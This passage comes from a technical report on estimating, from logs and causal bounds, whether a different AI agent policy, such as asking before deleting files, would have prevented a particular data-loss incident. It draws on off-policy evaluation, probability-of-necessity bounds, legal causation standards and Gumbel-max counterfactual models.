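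The correction depends on overlap, however. With few matching runs, a doubly robust estimate is mostly the model's prediction plus noise. Gottesman and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimate made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but that estimate reflected the model's overly favorable predictions, and the apparent advantage vanished when they used weights alone.

### Language-model agents

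The overlap problem is worse for language models because their actions are text. Two policies might delete the same temporary folder using differently written commands, which importance sampling would treat as different actions. The probability of a command is also the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, so small differences between models multiply even within one action.

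*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four benchmarks, including question answering and shopping on a simulated website. The ratios between a run's probabilities under the two policies spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers also trained a "world model" on logged runs to predict what the agent would see next, and let the new agent act inside it. They then replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of agents' actions with random ones and checked whether each method ranked the resulting versions correctly. On a scale from −1 (reversed ranking) to 1 (perfect ranking), the world model averaged 0.82, importance sampling averaged −0.61, and the variant of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights averaged 0.48.

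That is an advance, but it would not give a reviewer the 4% figure for B, because Liu and colleagues measured whether the policies were ranked correctly, not whether the estimated values were accurate. Most of the comparisons had only five points, and on one benchmark the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. It is also much easier to tell an agent from a version of itself that acts at random half the time than to compare two sensible confirmation policies.

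*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) weights responses by similarity in meaning instead of by probability. It collects responses from the new model and gives more weight to the old model's human-graded responses that resemble them. This recovers some overlap, since two wordings of the same command can count as nearly the same action. But similar text can have very different consequences. A command that deletes a folder may differ by one short option from a command that only lists what it would delete. The paper also evaluates single responses, not long runs in which each action changes what comes next.

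A company that still wants to use importance sampling needs accurate token probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that different software can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same model and input. The differences are small on average but extreme for a few tokens. A consistent error of 0.1% per token would make the weight of a 5,000-token run wrong by a factor of nearly 150. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some sampling settings also change the distribution from which tokens are drawn, so the probabilities the software reports may not be the ones it used. Saving the probabilities used during the run is safer than recomputing them during the review.

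### Hidden common causes

Good weights don't correct the estimate if the log omits why a policy was chosen. In the example with shared servers, B's harm rate across all jobs was 1%. Without the server type in the log, the reviewer would calculate 4%, and nothing in the data would look wrong. If operators had instead kept B for the easy jobs, the reviewer would have underestimated B's rate.

For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that replaces user approval with a classifier that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro*, the mode became the default on several plans but stayed opt-in for Enterprise and API customers. Comparing harm rates with and without it would therefore partly compare different kinds of customer. Users also differ in experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving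 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users give it more autonomy. If experienced users also attempt harder tasks, autonomy could look more dangerous than it is.

A hidden factor that affects every decision is especially damaging to these estimates. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a hidden coin flip slightly influences each action and alone determines the outcome, so the actions have no effect. If the agent takes action 1 with probability 59% when the outcome will be good and 41% when it will be bad, then among runs that take action 1 at all of 20 steps, good outcomes will be about 1,000 times as common as bad ones. The estimated success rate for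 always taking action 1 would be close to 100%, when the true rate is 50%, and even an infinite amount of data would not correct the error.

Without a limit on hidden confounding, the bounds on B's rate are nearly useless. B caused harm in 4 of the 100 jobs it handled and might have caused harm in any number of the other 4,900, so its rate across all 5,000 could be anything from 0.08% to 98%. Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that hidden factors have limited influence and affect only one decision. The second assumption fits the clean-up agent quite well if operators chose between A and B at the start of each job and then left the agent alone.

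The limit, Γ (gamma), is the largest factor by which the odds of getting B instead of A can differ between two jobs that look identical in the log. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden influence. When Γ is 2 and one job has a 1.5% chance of getting B, an identical-looking job has at most about a 3% chance.

For the clean-up agent, the odds of harm in the jobs that B handled were 4 to 96. If Γ is 2, the odds that B would have caused harm in the other 4,900 jobs are between half and twice that, which corresponds to rates of 2.0% to 7.7%. Across all 5,000 jobs, B's rate is then between 2.1% and 7.6%. The upper bound reaches A's 10% when Γ is about 2.7. Hidden confounding weaker than that could not, by itself, explain why B appears safer than A.

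Whether 2.7 is a lot depends on how operators behave. In the shared-server example, the odds of getting B were about 17 times as high on shared servers as elsewhere. If one recorded factor can matter that much, a hidden factor with an influence of 2.7 is entirely possible. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If we start from B's 95% interval instead of the 4% estimate, a Γ of 2 gives a range of about 0.6% to 18%.

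Namkoong and colleagues tested their more elaborate method for long runs on a sepsis simulator where hidden factors affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better up to a Γ of 5.6, whereas a cruder bound failed to show this at 1.75. If hidden factors can affect every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of steps. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they are then uninformative beyond a handful of steps for any realistic Γ.

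A sensitivity analysis also covers only the kind of error it models. In a stroke study, Rhee initially found that a learned policy outperformed the doctors (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for hidden confounders. But the outcome measure, disability after three months, largely reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. When Rhee adjusted the outcomes for this initial severity, the estimated benefit fell by three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

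### Actions the old policy never took

If the company had never used B, its logs would contain no requests for confirmation, because A never makes any. They would show what happens when the agent deletes files, but not whether staff read requests carefully or approve them out of habit. The logs would therefore be consistent with any harm rate for B from 0% to 100%. In the weighting formula, the old policy's probability of asking is zero, so no logged run can represent the runs in which the agent asks.

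A model will still produce an estimate when the logs contain few examples of an action, and that estimate can be dangerously wrong. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill sepsis patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no examples of minimal treatment to learn from, the algorithm rated it above treatments with known bad results.

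Li and colleagues call situations that a new policy often reaches but the logs barely cover "audit blind spots", and they propose covering them with a small number of targeted trials. For each combination of situation and action, their method compares its share of the new policy's activity (d) with its share of the combined data from logs and trials (q). It chooses the trials that minimize the sum of d²/q across all combinations. A combination that accounts for 10% of the new policy's activity but 0.1% of the data adds 10 to the sum, while one that accounts for 10% of both adds 0.1. In two simulated environments and a study using Waymo's driving logs, the method gave more accurate estimates than logs alone or other ways of choosing trials.

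Trials need new runs of the agent, which a reviewer may be able to get by restarting it from the moment of decision. A company can also gather evidence for future incidents by assigning B to a random 2% of jobs. Random assignment guarantees overlap and prevents hidden reasons from affecting which policy is used. But it is slow, because estimating B's harm rate to within one percentage point takes 1,500 runs of B, which would require 75,000 jobs.

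## Judging whether one particular incident would have been prevented

Suppose again that the harm rates are exactly 10% under policy A and 4% under policy B. These rates limit the possible answers to the question of whether B would have saved the customer's data, but they don't settle it.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took an aspirin for a headache and recovered. Recovery rates from a trial could have helped her decide whether to take the aspirin, but she can't learn from them whether her headache would have gone away without it.

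The customer is in the same position as Ann after her recovery. The quantity that would answer the customer's question is the probability of necessity:

PN = P(no harm under B | A was in force and harm occurred)

Of all the jobs in which A destroys data, PN is the proportion in which B would have spared it. (Dawid and colleagues call it the probability of causation.)

### Bounds from the two harm rates

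Let p be the harm rate under A and q the harm rate under B. Each job either would or would not end in harm under A, and likewise under B, which gives four combinations. Let x be the share of jobs that end in harm under A but not under B. The totals then determine the other three cells:

| | No harm under B | Harm under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under A | x | p − x | p |
| No harm under A | 1 − q − x | q − p + x | 1 − p |
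| Total | 1 − q | q | 1 |

An experiment can measure the totals. It can't measure x, because no job runs under both policies at once. But no cell can be negative, so x must be at least 0 and at least p − q, and it can't exceed p or 1 − q. PN is x divided by p, and therefore

max(0, 1 − q/p) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − q)/p)

In 1,000 jobs, policy A would cause harm in 100 and policy B in 40. If B's 40 were all among A's 100, B would have prevented harm in the other 60. If there were no overlap, B would have prevented harm in all 100. The probability that B would have prevented a particular incident caused under A (PN) is therefore between 0.6 and 1.

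The computer scientist Jin Tian and Pearl proved in 2000 that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. The upper bound is usually 1 and so not much use. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out, it falls below 1 only when the two rates add up to more than 1. If A caused harm in 90% of jobs and B in 30%, some jobs would have to fail under both, and PN would lie between 0.67 and 0.78. (There are also bounds for harm that comes in several degrees, which *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives.)

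The calculation is valid only if there is no confounding, meaning that the choice of A was unrelated to how dangerous the job was. The job must also resemble the jobs used to estimate the rates, and which jobs count as similar depends on what the reviewer knows. An outsider who knows only that this was a clean-up job can reasonably use the rates for clean-up jobs. An engineer who knows that the folder held a live database should use the rates for jobs involving live databases. The two may reach different probabilities for the same incident without either making a mistake.

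### Two assumptions that give a single number

Monotonicity is the assumption that the safer policy never causes harm in a case where the other policy would not have. It sets the bottom right cell of the table to zero, so x equals p − q and PN equals its lower bound, 1 − q/p. For the clean-up agent, PN is then 0.6.

Asking first can make things worse. While the agent waits for an answer, a disk may fill up and crash a database that prompt deletion would have saved. Monotonicity assumes that this never happens. If that is true, B's harm rate can't be higher than A's, so a higher rate for B would refute the assumption, but harm rates can't confirm it. Dawid and colleagues consider it a strong assumption, perhaps too strong, because it concerns both outcomes of the same case, and only one of them is ever observed.

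Another assumption is that the chance factors under B would have been independent of those under A, as if somebody had rolled the dice again. The harm under A is then no evidence about what would have happened under B, so PN is 1 − q, or 0.96.

The table below shows both assumptions for three versions of policy B, with A's harm rate at 10% throughout.

| Harm rate under B | Bounds on PN | PN under monotonicity | PN under independent noise |
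|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 9% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0 to 1 | Assumption impossible | 0.8 |

In the middle row, B is barely safer than A. A reviewer will conclude that B would probably not have helped if they assume monotonicity, but that it almost certainly would have if they assume independence. In the last row, B is twice as dangerous as A, yet under independence it still had an 80% chance of preventing the loss. This is possible because a policy that fails more often overall can still succeed in a case where A failed.

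A reviewer who trusts neither assumption can try several values in between. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) recommends doing this with the correlation between the two outcomes, which no data can identify. With harm rates of 10% and 4%, that correlation must lie between about −0.07 and 0.61. A value of 0.3 would give a PN of about 0.78.

### The rerun fallacy

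Reviewers can easily assume independence without noticing. They do so if they run the agent under B 100 times on jobs similar to the one that lost the data, find that the data survives in 96 runs, and conclude that asking first would have prevented the loss with a probability of 96%.

But the reruns draw their chance factors afresh, so the count estimates 1 − q, how often B avoids harm in general. The calculation doesn't use the fact that A caused harm in the original run. The problem is clear if the unchanged policy A is rerun 100 times. The data will survive in about 90 of those runs, so by the same reasoning A had a 90% chance of preventing the loss that it caused.

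The reruns are still useful if the reviewer runs both policies and treats the results as harm rates. Suppose that reruns of the actual job end in harm 50% of the time under A and 5% of the time under B. If those rates are right for the original run, PN is between 0.9 and 1, a much narrower range than 0.6 to 1, and the reviewer doesn't have to assume independence.

There is still a reasonable case for assuming independence. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a model in which the actual world and the imagined one share certain circumstances, while the remaining noise acts independently in each. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that if a model includes every real cause of an outcome and some chance still remains, the outcomes under different actions must be independent, given those causes. Beckers thinks such complete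 models are feasible for systems that people have built, including computer programs and AI systems.

Even if Beckers is right, 0.96 doesn't follow, because the independence holds only among jobs that share all the relevant circumstances. The figure would be correct if every job carried the same risk. Suppose instead that half the jobs carry no risk under either policy and that the other half have harm rates of 20% under A and 8% under B. The overall rates are still 10% and 4%, but this job must have been one of the risky ones because it lost data, so PN is 0.92. Or suppose that the circumstances fully determine the outcome, with 4% of jobs losing data under either policy and another 6% losing it only under A. Then PN is 0.6. The more the risk depends on the job rather than on chance, the further the true PN can be from an estimate based on fresh runs on a mix of jobs.

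The clean-up agent also relies on a person to approve its requests, and nobody has a complete model of that person.

### Adding sampling error

Companies rarely know harm rates exactly. In the logs described earlier, B had handled only 100 jobs, and the 95% interval for its harm rate ran from 1.1% to 9.9%. If we keep A's rate at 10%, the lower bound on PN could be anything from about 0.89 down to 0.01. Based on those logs, B might have prevented the loss in nearly all such cases or in hardly any.

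The independence figure would range only from 0.90 to 0.99. A busy reader will probably prefer it because it looks far more precise, even though it is less justified.

With 1,500 runs under B, the lower bound would lie between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. Further runs would bring it closer to 0.6, but no number of runs would close the gap between 0.6 and 1, which comes from the unknown overlap between the two policies' failures. A finding should therefore state the two kinds of uncertainty separately, so that readers can see which kind more data would reduce.

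### When operators chose the policy

The simple bounds can be wrong if operators chose between A and B for reasons missing from the log. Tian and Pearl also derived bounds for this case, which combine logs in which operators chose the policy with an experiment that measures how often harm would occur if every job ran under B.

lower bound = max(0, [P(harm) − P(harm | do(B))] / P(A, harm))

upper bound = min(1, [P(no harm | do(B)) − P(B, no harm)] / P(A, harm))

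Here P(harm) is the share of all logged jobs that ended in harm, P(A, harm) is the share that ran under A and ended in harm, and P(B, no harm) is the share that ran under B and ended without harm.

Suppose operators gave 500 jobs to A, of which 50 ended in harm, and 500 to B, of which 10 did. An experiment on the same mix of jobs shows that B's true harm rate is 4%, so B would have caused harm in 40 of the 1,000 jobs. Ten of those 40 were among the jobs B actually handled, so the other 30 were among A's. At most 30 of A's 50 harmful jobs would therefore have ended in harm under B too. B would have prevented at least 20 of the 50, so the lower bound is 0.4. Comparing the observed rates of 10% and 2% would have put it at 0.8, which is too high because the operators had been giving B the easy jobs.

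Confounding can also raise the lower bound. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 patients per thousand die with the drug and 14 without it. These rates alone give a lower bound of 0.125. Among patients who decide for themselves, however, 2 per thousand of those who take the drug die, compared with 28 per thousand of those who don't.

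Suppose 1,000 patients chose the drug and 1,000 refused it. If nobody had taken it, 14 per thousand would have died, or 28 in all. Since 28 of those who refused it did die, they account for all of these deaths, and nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. That includes the two who took it and died, so PN is 1 and the drug killed Mr. A.

The example shows how much combining the data can reveal, but its conclusion is fragile. If the experiment had found 15 deaths per thousand without the drug instead of 14, the lower bound would have fallen from 1 to 0. PN concerns only the people who took the drug and died, a group so small that a slight error in the overall rates can change the bound a lot. The same problem arises with an agent that rarely causes harm. A reviewer who uses these bounds should have a lot of data and good reason to believe that the logs and the experiment cover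 the same mix of jobs.

### How context can settle the matter

More detail about the same jobs can be more useful than data on additional jobs. Suppose the company looks again at its clean-up jobs and finds that half run by day and half at night.

By day, customers' programs are using the files. Under A, the agent deletes some that are in use and causes harm in 20% of daytime jobs. Under B, the owner of the files, who is at work, reads the request and always catches the mistake. At night, the files are idle and A never causes harm. Under B, the request waits until morning, and by the time somebody approves it, programs have started saving new data in the same folders, so B causes harm in 8% of night jobs.

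The overall rates are still 10% and 4%, but PN is now exactly 1. The loss occurred under A, so the job must have run by day, when B never causes harm. The reviewer can infer this from the loss itself, so they don't need a record of when the job ran.

Monotonicity is false because in 8% of night jobs, B destroys data that A would have left alone. A reviewer who relied on monotonicity would have reported a PN of 0.6 and could not have detected the error from the overall rates.

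Dawid and colleagues give a general formula for a lower bound that uses context. Within each context, we subtract B's harm rate from A's and count a negative result as zero. We then average these differences, weighted by how common each context is, and divide by A's overall harm rate. Here the lower bound is (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0) / 10% = 1. It is never lower than the bound that ignores context.

Most contexts help less than that. In one example, a treatment lowers the recovery rate from 24% to 12% in one half of the population and raises it from 12% to 60% in the other. If the data don't distinguish the two groups, the lower bound on the probability that the treatment caused a patient's recovery is 0.5. If the data distinguish them but this patient's group is unknown, the bound rises to 0.67. It is 0.8 if the patient is known to come from the second group, and 0 if from the first.

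Context can also weaken the customer's case. Suppose the deleted folder belonged to someone who approves every request without reading it, so that jobs on that folder lose the data under either policy. Then PN is 0 for this incident, even though the overall bounds were 0.6 and 1. Those bounds describe the average over all the losses that A causes, and the PN for a single loss can fall outside them.

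Knowing how a policy works can also lower the upper bound. Suppose aspirin works only by producing some measurable change in the body, which occurs in 25% of people who take it and 2.5% of those who don't. Suppose also that 90% of people with the change recover, compared with 10% of those without it. The recovery rates are then 30% with aspirin and 12% without, and the usual bounds would be 0.6 and 1. But a quarter of the people who took aspirin and recovered did so without the change, so aspirin is unlikely to have caused their recovery. Dawid and colleagues calculate that the upper bound falls to 0.76. A similar argument would apply to the clean-up agent if some losses happened in a way that a confirmation step doesn't affect.

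### The but-for test

Courts have long dealt with this question by applying the but-for test, in which they decide whether the harm would have occurred but for what the defendant did. *March v Stramare*, an Australian case discussed in *Causality and Association* (2007), applies the test to harms with a single cause. The usual civil standard of proof, "more probable than not", corresponds to a PN above one half.

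The ratio p/q is the relative risk. The lower bound on PN is 1 − q/p, so it exceeds one half when the relative risk is above 2. The clean-up agent's relative risk is 2.5. If the rates are right and nothing distinguishes this job from the others, the customer has met the standard without assuming monotonicity or independence.

Some courts have reasoned this way. In 1982, a US federal court considered cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. It held that a relative risk above 2 meant "a greater than 50% chance" that the vaccine was responsible for a given case, as quoted in Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer*. Other courts have not strictly required a relative risk above 2. According to *Causality and Association*, American case law offers equal authority for and against requiring it.

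The mathematics supports those who don't insist on a threshold of 2, because a relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below one half. If B's harm rate is 9%, the relative risk is only 1.1, but PN could still be anything from 0.1 to 1. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, concludes that below 2 the statistics alone don't settle whether causation is more likely than not, although they may do so together with other evidence. A court with no other evidence must decide against the plaintiff, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A reviewer has no such rule and should not conclude that an incident was not preventable just because nobody has shown that it was.

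Good evidence about a group may not be enough to show what caused harm to an individual. Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The court was prepared to consider that an 80 mg dose could cause diabetes, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown this for lower doses. In the two individual cases chosen for closer attention, it held that the plaintiffs could not establish that the drug had caused their diabetes.

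An incident can also have several but-for causes. The data might have survived if the agent had asked first, and it would also have survived if somebody had backed it up. Both claims can be true, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1. Finding that a backup would certainly have saved the data therefore doesn't show that asking first would have been useless. Some methods for compensation claims divide responsibility into shares. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims*, for example, describes ways to apportion a disease between a patient's work and other factors. These shares may help decide who pays what, but they are not probabilities that the harm would have been prevented.

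### Harm that would have come later

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins object that comparing harm rates can badly understate how many people an exposure has harmed. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when only 18 would have without the radiation.

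One explanation is that the radiation caused six cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. Another is that it brought on every case five years early, so that without it six soldiers would still have been healthy at the end of the 20 years and the other 18 would have fallen ill later than they did. Both explanations would produce the same data, but the radiation harmed a quarter of the patients under the first and all of them under the second. If the law compensates patients only when the radiation more probably than not contributed to their disease, nobody should be compensated under the first explanation and everybody should be under the second. A larger study would not help to distinguish the two explanations.

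This objection applies even if monotonicity holds. Suppose that, over a month, 100 customers lose data under A and 40 would have lost it under B. The comparison shows that B would have kept 60 customers' data safe until the end of the month. The other 40 might have lost theirs at the same moment under B as under A, or three weeks later.

Schachtman Law, a litigator's blog, replies that such objections are "potentially true" but that the party relying on them must prove them. It also says that where there is serious evidence that an exposure affects people differently, researchers can study the relevant subgroup. This is a fair rule for courts, but putting the burden of proof on one side doesn't make the simpler explanation more likely.

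It is better for a reviewer to include a deadline in the claim, such as "The customer's data would still have existed at the end of the job." Greenland and Robins accept that comparing rates answers the right question when all that matters is whether harm has occurred by a certain time. But the reviewer should have a reason for choosing the deadline. Over 120 years, rabies causes no additional deaths, because all its victims would have died of something else by then. At the other extreme, delaying a deletion by two hours could save everything if the company backs up its files every night. If a delay would have been valuable in itself, the reviewer should say how long it would have lasted. An earlier response to the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, might only have postponed it.

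### Dawid's objection to counterfactuals

Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, raised a more radical objection to the two-by-two table itself. He argued that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions people make about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For the clean-up agent, for example, the same harm rates give 0.6 or 0.96 depending on an assumption that no experiment can test.

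*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) takes the objection further, arguing that outcomes under actions nobody took can be real only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics completely determine the future. If the result of asking would have depended on genuine chance, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out, in which case the table divides jobs into groups that don't exist.

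The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts about half of Dawid's argument. It agrees that data can't refute claims about how outcomes under the two policies are combined (the cells of the table), beyond what the rates already imply. But data can refute claims about how often harm occurs under each policy (the totals), so those claims are ordinary science.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactuals are predictions. To say that aspirin cured Ann's headache is to predict that it will help her next time, and one can test this by following people through several headaches. Pearl acknowledges that the test assumes a person's response to aspirin stays the same. A similar assumption is only partly plausible for AI agents. If the arrangement of the customer's folders caused the data loss, the same job will probably go wrong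 again under A, and the company can try B on it. If an unlucky random draw caused the loss, the next run will have a different draw, and the company will learn nothing from it about the original one.

Pearl also argues that any counterfactual claim that matters must affect some decision, and that we can judge the claim by how well that decision turns out. This works for a doctor choosing a treatment, but not for a judge awarding damages, because nothing that happens later will show whether the award was correct.

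*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives what I think is the best reply, which is that we have to analyse counterfactuals to find out which are testable and what assumptions the others need. For example, the lower bound of 0.6 follows from measurable rates, but anyone who refused to write down the table would not have found it.

Dawid now accepts that some questions require counterfactuals. He and Musio argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting an action's effects but needed for deciding whether an action caused a known outcome. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he admits that he has not "been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me".

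The remaining objection is that we partly choose the imagined world ourselves. Dawid and Musio mention lawsuits in which US states sought to recover health costs from tobacco companies that had concealed the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been open, more people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and their care might have cost the states more. The claim makes sense only if we imagine people living exactly as long as they did but in better health. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science".

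Dawid and colleagues end their paper by sympathizing with the judge who must decide whether something is more probable than not when the best available evidence puts its probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

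## Following the alternative through many steps: how the noise model decides

A run is a chain of steps, though this report has so far treated it as one event that ends well or badly. The log often shows at which step things went wrong. To use that evidence, a reviewer has to specify how chance would have acted at every step of a run that never took place. There are many more ways to do this when each step has several possible outcomes than when a single event has two.

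### A run as a chain of states

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the run is in one of a finite list of states, the agent chooses an action, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. As a structural causal model, it has two equations:

next state = f(state, action, noise)

action = π(state)

Here π is the policy, and the noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps. For the clean-up agent, the states might be "files untouched", "request waiting", "files deleted, data safe" and "customer data lost". The company can use logs or trials to estimate the transition probabilities, which are how often each state follows another after a given action.

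To follow an alternative policy, the reviewer applies Pearl's three steps to each recorded transition: infer what the noise at that step could have been, change the policy, and recompute. The result is a counterfactual Markov decision process with the same states and actions as the original, but its transition probabilities differ from step to step because each recorded transition gives different evidence about the noise at that step.

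Under any noise model, if the alternative policy takes the recorded action in the recorded state, the next state is also the recorded one, because the noise is the same. The imagined run therefore matches the log until the first different action. If it later returns to the state that the log shows for that moment and takes the recorded action, it matches the log again. In between, what happens depends on the noise model.

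### One step with four possible outcomes

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with a single step and four possible outcomes. The probabilities depend on the action:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

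Outcome 2 occurred. What would have happened under the alternative action?

A computer could produce these outcomes by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and dividing that range into segments, one for each outcome, with lengths equal to the probabilities. Suppose the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Under the action taken, outcome 2 has the segment from 0.25 to 0.5, and since outcome 2 occurred, the number drawn must lie there. Under the alternative, outcome 1 has no segment, outcome 2 runs from 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.5, so the same number is certain to give outcome 3.

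If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, the number drawn still lies between 0.25 and 0.5. But under the alternative, outcome 4 covers the range from 0.25 to 0.75, so the answer is certainly outcome 4.

A third order, 2, 1, 3, 4, puts outcome 2 between 0 and 0.25 under both actions. The answer is then certainly outcome 2.

All three orders produce exactly the frequencies in the table, so no experiment can distinguish them. Each of outcomes 2, 3 and 4 is certain under one order and impossible under the other two, so without a noise model the bounds on its probability are 0 and 1. Only outcome 1 is ruled out, because it never occurs under the alternative.

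### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

With the first order, switching actions turns outcome 2 into outcome 3, which is strange because the switch makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose an assumption that excludes such cases, which they call counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, switching actions can change the observed outcome i to another outcome j only if the switch multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i.

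In the example, switching multiplies the probabilities of outcomes 1 to 4 by 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Since outcome 2 occurred, stability excludes outcomes 1 and 3 and leaves 2 and 4, but doesn't determine how likely each is. The second and third orders both satisfy stability here, yet one makes outcome 4 certain and the other makes outcome 2 certain.

To get a single number, Oberst and Sontag use a particular noise model, the Gumbel-max model. For each outcome j, it draws a random number u_j between 0 and 1 and computes g_j = −log(−log u_j), which has what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The outcome is the one with the largest value of

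log p_j + g_j

where p_j is its probability under the action in question. This rule reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. When the action changes, the p_j change and the g_j stay the same.

The rule is easier to follow as a race. If we write e_j for −log u_j, the outcome with the largest log p_j + g_j is the one with the smallest e_j / p_j. If e_j is the length of runner j's track and p_j is the runner's speed, then e_j / p_j is their finishing time, and the first to finish is the outcome. When the track lengths are drawn at random in this way, each runner's chance of winning is their speed divided by the sum of all the speeds.

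Runner 2 won the race under the action taken. Under the alternative, the tracks are the same, but runner 1 doesn't start, runner 3 slows from 0.3 to 0.25, and runner 4 speeds up from 0.2 to 0.5. Only runner 4 could now beat runner 2.

Runner 2, whose speed is 0.25 in both races, wins both if they beat each rival at the faster of that rival's two speeds. Those speeds are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5, so the probability of winning both races is

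0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.25 / 1.3 ≈ 0.19

Runner 2 wins the first race with probability 0.25. Given that they won it, they also win the second with probability (0.25 / 1.3) / 0.25 = 1/1.3, or about 0.77. The remaining 0.23 is the conditional probability of outcome 4.

With only two outcomes, stability amounts to monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model gives 0.6 for the clean-up agent's harm rates of 10% and 4%.

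### Other noise models that fit the same data

Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any general noise model besides Gumbel-max satisfied stability. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that others do. They computed the highest and lowest answers that stable models can give to the same question, and the two differed.

Stronger assumptions can make the counterfactual unique. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), it is unique if sampling follows a Thurstone model, in which each outcome gets a score plus its own independent noise and the outcome with the highest total is chosen. But we would then need to know whether the world works by adding noise to scores.

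Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, optimise the noise model. They train a family of models that all reproduce the same probabilities, and choose the one that does best on a chosen criterion, such as estimating the effect of a treatment with the least variance. They also prove that the Gumbel-max model doesn't make the imagined outcome agree with the observed one as often as possible. In the four-outcome example, agreement could be certain, but the Gumbel-max model gives it a probability of 0.77.

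Optimising in this way makes sense for estimating an average effect, because every compatible noise model gives the same average and a less variable estimate is better. In an incident review, compatible noise models can give different answers about the customer's data, and a model's low variance is no reason to believe its answer.

### The sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tried their method on a simple simulator of patients with sepsis. Each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and doctors can start or stop three treatments at each step. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. A discharge scores +1 and a death scores −1. If neither has happened after 20 steps, the score is 0.

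The simulated doctors followed a very good policy, except that they took a random alternative action 5% of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, and estimated transition probabilities from what was left. They then computed a new treatment policy that looked best under this flawed model.

The researchers deliberately set the new policy up to fail. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the doctors averaged 0.31. The model predicted that the new policy would average 0.81, but it averaged −0.27 when the researchers ran it in the simulator. Adding the Gumbel-max model and following each recorded patient through the new policy gave a similarly optimistic estimate.

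The individual predictions were more useful. According to the model, about 10% of the patients died but would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients. All five imagined runs matched the record until the third time point, when the new policy first chose a different treatment, and then ended in a quick discharge. But the patient's full record showed dangerously low glucose at several points where the new policy would have stopped treatment. The model had no glucose data, and it had learned that patients whose other three signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

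The experiment supports using imagined runs to find mistakes in a model. A doctor can't easily check an average of 0.81, but can check a claim that a particular patient would have gone home on a particular day. *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (Oberst, 2019) applies the same procedure to a sepsis policy learned from real patient data.

The example doesn't show that the Gumbel-max model correctly predicts what would have happened to individuals. The error came from the transition probabilities, so no choice of noise model would have corrected it. Restoring the missing variables wasn't enough either, because the model then had 1,440 states instead of 144 and only 1,000 patients to learn from. It predicted an average of 0.58, while the true average was −0.19.

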